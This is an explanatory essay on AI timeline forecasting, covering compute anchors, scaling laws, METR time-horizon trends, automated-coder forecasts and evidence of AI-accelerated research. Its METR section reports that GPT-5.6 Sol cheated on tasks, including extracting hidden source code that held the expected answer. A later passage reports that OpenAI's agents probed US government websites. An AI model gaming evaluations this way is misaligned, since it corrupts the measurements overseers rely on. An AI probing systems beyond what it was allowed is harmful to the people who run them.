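Her main reason was that she now had a less capable model in mind. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. By August 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the other abilities. If people alone would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, and AI systems made their work ten times faster, it would take one year.

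The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and that learning to do this would require very long training tasks. A model that writes code and runs machine-learning experiments might not need this ability. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that language models of roughly brain size, trained with a horizon of about one second, would be enough.

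Another reason was that profitable early systems could attract more investment and speed up research, which her simple trend lines had left out. She had also set the 2020 starting point for hardware nearly ten times too low. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. However, DeepMind's Chinchilla study gave her a reason to expect a later date, because it showed that large models need more training data than she had assumed.

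Cotra listed these reasons roughly in order of importance, so most of the change came from reconsidering what the model would have to do, a question that measuring computing power could not have settled.

### A threshold without the brain

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* sets the threshold from scaling laws alone. If a model could write something as long as a scientific paper that nobody could tell from a human expert's work, it could presumably do the expert's job. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows, so they can be used to estimate the compute needed for imitation this good. The estimate is an upper bound, because a model might do the job without imitating a person so closely.

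The rest works much like Cotra's report, with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The method avoids biological comparisons with worms and genomes, but forecasters still have to decide how long the imitation must remain convincing, and the scaling laws must hold far beyond the range in which they have been tested. Epoch AI offers the model as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict.

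### A worked example

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. The wait for a threshold T, counted from a run of that size, is

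years = log(T / (5 × 10²⁶)) / log(15)

For 10³⁰ FLOP this is log(2,000) / log(15), or 2.8 years. For 10³⁶ it is 7.9 years. Each further factor of ten adds 0.85 years as long as the growth lasts.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Each factor of ten | Years to 10³⁰ | Years to 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 15x | 0.85 years | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms 3x | 4.5x | 1.5 years | 5.1 | 14.3 |
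| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 2.3x | 2.8 years | 9.1 | 25.7 |
| Spending and algorithms both stop | 1.5x | 5.8 years | 19 | 54 |

If developers stop raising their budgets, physical compute can still grow as chips improve. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and the second and fourth rows use this rate. If spending stopped growing after four years, the date for 10³⁰ would not change, because developers would already have passed it, but the wait for 10³⁶ would lengthen from 7.9 to 11 years.

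The table also shows that the choice of threshold matters less when growth is faster. A millionfold difference in the estimate of compute required shifts the date by about 17 years at Cotra's growth rate, but by only about five at 15-fold growth. People with very different estimates may therefore predict similar dates, provided they expect the growth to continue.

These thresholds are in FLOP and assume the algorithms in use at the start. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so putting her numbers straight into the formula gives a date that is too late. Threefold gains a year come to a factor of 243 over five years, which would bring the date about two years closer.

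### How fast are algorithms improving?

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4x to 6x a year, which changes the 2.8-year wait by only about three months in either direction. The threefold figure for algorithms is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1x to 300x a year. The newsletter's best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. In the worked example, that interval puts 10³⁶ between 3.9 and 9.3 years away.

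Researchers usually estimate this progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how little compute a model needs to reach it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after about the same training compute, which suggests gains of 2x to 5x a year. But companies often don't disclose their training compute, many trends rest on a handful of models, and a developer can tune a model to a particular test. Published estimates also miss some of the improvements in post-training, the later stage that produces reasoning models.

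It is also unclear where the gains come from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Yet their designs are fairly similar. Better training data could explain much of the gain, since companies now filter their data heavily and use other models to write some of it.

Some algorithms also save more compute in larger training runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training, the first and main stage of training, to such algorithms. Its researchers found that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but this is a bold extrapolation because the experiments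 stopped at 10¹⁸.

If the result holds, multiplying five by three is misleading, because some of the threefold gain requires bigger training runs. A halt in spending would then slow algorithmic progress too, and the true wait would fall somewhere between the second and fourth rows of the table. Improvements in data are evidence against this pessimistic reading. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do. That limited growth is also a reason to doubt that the fivefold average since 2020 describes the most recent models.

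### How the 2020 inputs turned out

Cotra assumed that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The estimate was close, though errors partly cancelled out. Hardware was cheaper than she had assumed, so developers presumably needed less money.

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. He also found its forecasts of spending and hardware prices close, and attributed its late median mostly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. She lowered this rate to about 1.3x because researchers could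 aim directly at an image benchmark but not yet at a transformative model. Epoch AI later estimated 3x a year, which compounds to a 243-fold gain over five years, compared with about fourfold at Cotra's rate.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist had also complained that the model looked elaborate but depended on a few weakly supported numbers, including this one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argued that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values instead of ranges for inputs like this one. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

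The arithmetic in *Takeoff speeds update* suggests that correcting the growth rates is not enough to bring the forecast to about 2030, although Alexander argues that it is. The post re-runs a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, a successor to Cotra's that allows for AI systems speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's growth rates alone move the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get earlier dates, the post also assumes that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, and the two changes together give late 2028. Across a range of scenarios that include a slowdown in spending, the mean is 2030.

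The growth rates therefore account for only about half of the shift, and a new threshold accounts for the rest. As the post acknowledges, the percentage behind that threshold is hard to support with evidence. Alexander's review also relies on Epoch AI's growth rates, so neither assessment independently confirms the other.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

In a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected biological anchors altogether. He argued that the amount of computation used by evolution or a brain is almost no guide to how much a machine would need, because engineers can find designs that use computation in completely different ways. Alexander's *Bio Anchors* connects this to a second argument, about sudden changes of method. AI has already moved from hand-written rules to tree search and then to deep learning, and another such change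 could greatly reduce the computation needed for human-level AI. Yudkowsky therefore expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacks assumptions that the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. His *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method, which is to limit the range of reasonable dates. If evolution produced intelligence by blind trial and error, a project that could afford as much computation as evolution used should be able to produce it too.

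Even that upper bound may be too low. Organisms evolved in an environment the size of a planet, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether the anchor includes enough computation to simulate such an environment. The lower end is also disputable, because a sufficiently good new method could need less computation than any of the anchors.

Alexander concludes in his review that no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky had in mind has happened since 2020, and that AI has improved mostly through the growth in effective compute that Cotra's approach assumes. But Yudkowsky had also argued for dates before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would invent something better, and Alexander thinks that conclusion now looks right. He also found that the strange anchors hardly affect the forecast. Removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with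 a horizon of hours to days leaves it almost unchanged, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

### Enough computing power, but no AI

A project could also have all the compute it needs and still fail. One reader of Astral Codex Ten compared the method to predicting fusion power from the date industry can manufacture the magnets, and concluded that Cotra's date should be a lower bound. Some forecasters in Hadshar's account similarly argued that deep learning has limits that no amount of scaling will remove.

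Cotra's report partly allows for this by giving about an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods with a large but not astronomical amount of compute would work. A reader who thinks the chance is 40% could roughly halve the probabilities for the next few decades and keep the rest of the model. Deep learning has continued to improve with scale since 2020, which favours her figure over the lower one but can't show that the improvement will continue all the way to the threshold.

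A more specific worry is that training data will run short. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that Cotra's median model needs 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens. Developers have since turned to text written by other models, and images, audio and video add more data. These sources may still not provide enough data of the right kind for tasks that take months, where a single example is expensive to produce.

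### How long can the growth last?

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold. At these rates, the largest run's share of the available computing power doubles every year. If it started at 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

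Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in compute, but that source of growth is nearly exhausted. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, it makes more sense to wait for better chips and algorithms than to train for longer. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

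Electricity supply has not yet stopped the expansion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts more than ten in 2027. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These budgets also pay for experiments and for serving customers, so they are much larger than the cost of any one training run.

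Money is likely to be the tighter limit. Following Cotra, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* treats spending 1% of US output, or $233 billion, on a single training run as an important threshold. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from GPT-4.5's $400 million in early 2025 to the threshold by around 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* also predicts that the present pace will become unaffordable at about that time, unless investors can see that AGI is very close.

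In the worked example, developers pass 10³⁰ FLOP before funding runs short, but they don't reach 10³⁶ until after 2030, when growth would probably be slower. Transformative AI should therefore come within a few years if it needs the smaller amount, but it could take well over the 7.9 years that the formula gives if it needs the larger one.

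## Can the growth of measured abilities give a date?

Forecasters can also track what AI systems can do over time and extend the trend, without estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs. Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research until 1993, tried a very simple version of this in 2012. He asked people with about twenty years of experience in a branch of AI what fraction of the distance to human-level ability that branch had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up.

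Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* lists the replies he collected up to 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. If progress continued at Mitchell's rate of 5% in 20 years, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

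AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses Hanson's replies to calculate a median of 372 years, counted from 2020. The same calculation on AI Impacts' own 2016 survey gives 36 years. Experience explains part of this difference. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with at least 20 years in their field imply 142 years, while the answers of those with less than ten years imply 24. Newcomers may overrate recent work, or most of the progress may have been recent. The second explanation fits the 67% of respondents who said progress in their field was accelerating, and it undermines Hanson's calculation, which assumes a constant speed.

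Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, criticized the method in May 2022 in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post by Jotto999 (2022). He gave OpenAI's then-current model ten random letter-string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used to study analogy, and it got nine right. He also thought language processing had advanced far more since 2013 than Cardie's 20% in twenty years would suggest. Ten puzzles don't cover all of human analogy, and Christiano admitted he couldn't judge some of the other fields. But at Mitchell's rate, her field should have moved only 2.5 percentage points closer to human level in the decade after her answer, which is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose language model solving its standard puzzles.

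Hanson's respondents also had no common way to judge what counted as 5% of the distance. Extending a trend requires a scale that two people would read the same way.

### From timed tasks to a trend

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its scale has become the most widely used for forecasts of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

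METR first pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The January 2026 version of METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded.

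A model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure. Models generally fail more often on longer tasks. METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of success. METR fits the curve to the results by adjusting β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

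The last step is to plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and its slope gives the doubling time.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
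| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

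### How fast does the horizon double?

METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the recent pace or the longer record is the better guide.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, though the model had not changed.

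In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and exaggerated the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the earlier figures in the table and the doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days do not. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, so it probably adds only a few days to the 89-day figure.

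Forecasters who looked at the data after this correction estimated a slightly slower pace. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo revised his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months, and Eli Lifland revised his from 5.5 months to 4.5 months.

### From twelve hours to a working month

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours to one working month takes log₂(167 / 12), or 3.8 doublings. Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time and adding the result to February 2026 gives a date.

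The table also gives dates for an 80% success rate, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half of their assignments. Under the curve formula, this shorter horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply a β of roughly 0.6 and an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, which must double 7.1 times to reach a month.

| Doubling time | One working month at 50% success | One working month at 80% success |
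|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | December 2029 |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the predicted date by 10 to 22 months. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same pace, and METR has found that their trends are very similar. Many jobs need much higher reliability than 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result. The curve would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this estimate is unreliable because the curve fits very short tasks badly.

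If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only one doubling time, which is three to seven months. METR's confidence intervals often extend that far, to half and to double the estimate. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, for instance, reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. At four months per doubling, this would delay the date for a horizon of one working month by about three months.

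The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter time horizon. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% earlier.

An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice too long, but the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could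 move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The published data could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, which might change the doubling time.

### When the tasks run out

Models can also improve beyond the range that a test can measure. In the January suite, only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the suite could not test whether a model had reached a 167-hour horizon. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

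When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about eighteen months of progress at four months per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

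A further problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily for longer tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the progress after GPT-4 look less impressive. It casts less doubt on the recent trend, because the growth from one hour to twelve between February 2025 and February 2026 was all above 30 minutes. It is unknown whether the pattern continues for tasks of 100 hours.

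On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

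### Why a month-long horizon would not be human-level AI

METR says that a horizon of one working day would not mean AI could automate every job, and its reasons apply equally to a horizon of one working month. One is that the people it times have never seen the project before. An employee who already knows the company's code, customers and earlier decisions may need far less time, so a task that METR counts as a month of work could take that employee a week or two.

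METR's tasks also come almost entirely from software and related fields. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than the one for software, but grows at the same rate, is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a little over two years at four months per doubling, or three and a half years at 196 days. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also includes physical work, which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

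Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap is large and growing. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how their own staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. In OpenAI's internal work, the horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

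The slower growth matters more for a forecast than the lower level. If the horizon for real work were always a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, it would lag by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the fast pace. But if it doubles only half as often, the lag keeps growing. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term difference, and Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic. Still, his figures are closer to what people mean by doing a job, so a forecaster should probably allow for a slower trend in ordinary work than in benchmarks.

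### A second scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. A model that scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one may be as able as a model that took only a test of medium difficulty and scored 50%. To make such results comparable, Epoch AI estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, that together best reproduce the known scores:

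expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This curve is nearly the same as METR's, but the difficulty D is estimated from the models' own results instead of from how long tasks take people. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, if enough models have been tested on both.

Epoch AI scores models' capabilities in arbitrary units, with GPT-5 at 150. It gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and it gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

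No score on this index corresponds to human-level AI, so the index can give a date only if it is connected to another measure. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, and their time horizons are 5.9 doublings apart, or about four points per doubling. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double roughly every three and a half months. This conversion is rough because it rests on two models, but the resulting doubling time falls between the 89-day and four-month estimates. The same conversion gives GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of around 64 hours, far above the range in which METR trusted its January suite.

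The agreement makes it less likely that the fast trend since 2024 is an accident of METR's choice of tasks. Naam's objection still applies, because the index also relies on benchmarks, which mostly contain tidy problems with easily checked answers.

### From a trend to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses these measures to predict narrower events than human-level AI. One is the arrival of an automated coder, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group considers this important because an automated coder could speed up the rest of AI research.

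Its model starts with the time horizon an automated coder would need. It uses the past relation between time horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute such a system would take. It then projects when a company will have that much, allowing for AI's own contribution to the research.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. METR's new task suite, new models and the shorter doubling time all contributed. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

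Going from an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings. At a constant four months each, they would end in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. The trend reaches his date only if the doublings get faster.

| Each doubling takes | One working month at 50% (3.8 doublings) | One working year at 80% (10.7 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
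| 4 months throughout | May 2027 | September 2029 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | March 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% more each time | July 2027 | January 2032 |

A small change in the pace moves the nearer date by only about two months, but the more distant one by years. Two arguments are common for expecting faster doublings. The first is that AI may speed up the research that improves it. The second is that each doubling may demand less new skill than the one before, since a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. If so, an AI with every skill needed for long projects would have an infinite horizon. METR's data up to March 2025 did not support this second argument, because a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a curve that rises to infinity.

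Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this dependence a huge weakness of their approach. They also admit that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

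The group prefers uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method extends the growth of uplift minus 1. As an invented example, suppose AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, an automated coder would make them 5 times as fast, and the excess over 1 doubles every six months. The excess would have to rise from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or eighteen months. Uplift is a much closer measure of the milestone than benchmark tasks are, but the method still requires a guess at the level of uplift that counts as automation. The new methods made the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

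### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Much larger changes followed in November 2026, after METR published a study of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, uses RSI to mean recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then improves the next version even faster. Rodriguez writes that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

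The main evidence for the acceleration is a graph of test scores for every Claude model, including three stronger ones that Anthropic had not released. The line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR ruled out more computing power as the cause. It thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blogger's review of the study, notes that the released models alone support a different reading, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't show a doubling either. Its best score rose by 17 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, about the same rate as before. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

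The cause is even harder to check. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Anthropic has published its own measure, in which Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, but its own models made these ratings. Leading a large share of the work also doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed, because researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish or decide which results to trust.

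Naam's data suggest that AI contributes less to difficult research than benchmark scores imply. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, though, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's findings about Anthropic. The two could also measure different things, since METR's estimate applies to abilities that are easy to test. If progress in those abilities has doubled while judgment improves slowly, people will remain the bottleneck in choosing what to research, and the feedback will be weaker than the scores suggest.

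Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, found METR's study persuasive. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. All the group's forecasters now think it will probably arrive during 2027. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

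That is a large change to base on one study whose central reasoning is mostly secret. The study's estimate is also uncertain, ranging from an acceleration of 1.3, which would be modest, to one of 3, which would be dramatic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date greatly.

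### What could slow the trend

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reason to expect this is that developers have recently devoted a rapidly growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. While that share was small, they could multiply the amount without using much more compute overall. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total, the compute for it can only grow as fast as the total does. If the doubling time rose from 4 months back to 196 days in January 2027, the projected date for reaching a working month at 50% success would move from May 2027 to around July. The date for a working year at 80% would move from September 2029 to about April 2031.

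Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more basic objection. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, horizons for software tasks could keep doubling for years without leading to AI that can do everything people can. The rapid growth so far is evidence that such models can learn long and complicated tasks, but it is much less informative about physical work or judgment, where tests are few and results weaker. A forecaster can allow for LeCun's view by giving some probability to the measured trend never reaching human-level AI.

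Companies and governments may also deliberately slow AI development. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. A pause of a few weeks by one company hardly changes a forecast for the whole field, since its competitors carry on and its own researchers can still work on better methods. If all the leading companies stopped both training and research for a long time, every date in the tables would be delayed by at least the length of the pause. The AI Futures Project assumes no such substantial slowdown in its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so anyone who thinks one is likely should expect a later date.

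## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody can yet score the dates in the previous sections, because human-level AI hasn't arrived and most of the dates are still ahead. The few predictions whose dates have passed, such as the 2016 AI Impacts survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025, provide little evidence of accuracy. We have to judge forecasters by nearer predictions, such as what score a model will get on a test in two years, and then decide how much their accuracy on those tells us about the distant ones.

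A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration isn't enough, though. If half of the events on a list happen, someone who says 50% for every one is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards being confident and right. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

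80% for an event that happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

80% for an event that doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, so anyone who scores higher than 0.25 would have done better by doing the same.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Dates fifty years apart were common. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the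 rest.

The two researchers concluded that forecasters showed no sign of expertise in predicting AI. They had expected this, because people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts AI may wait decades to find out.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction instead. Its "expert authority" label covered both experts who gave no argument and laypeople who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

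| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

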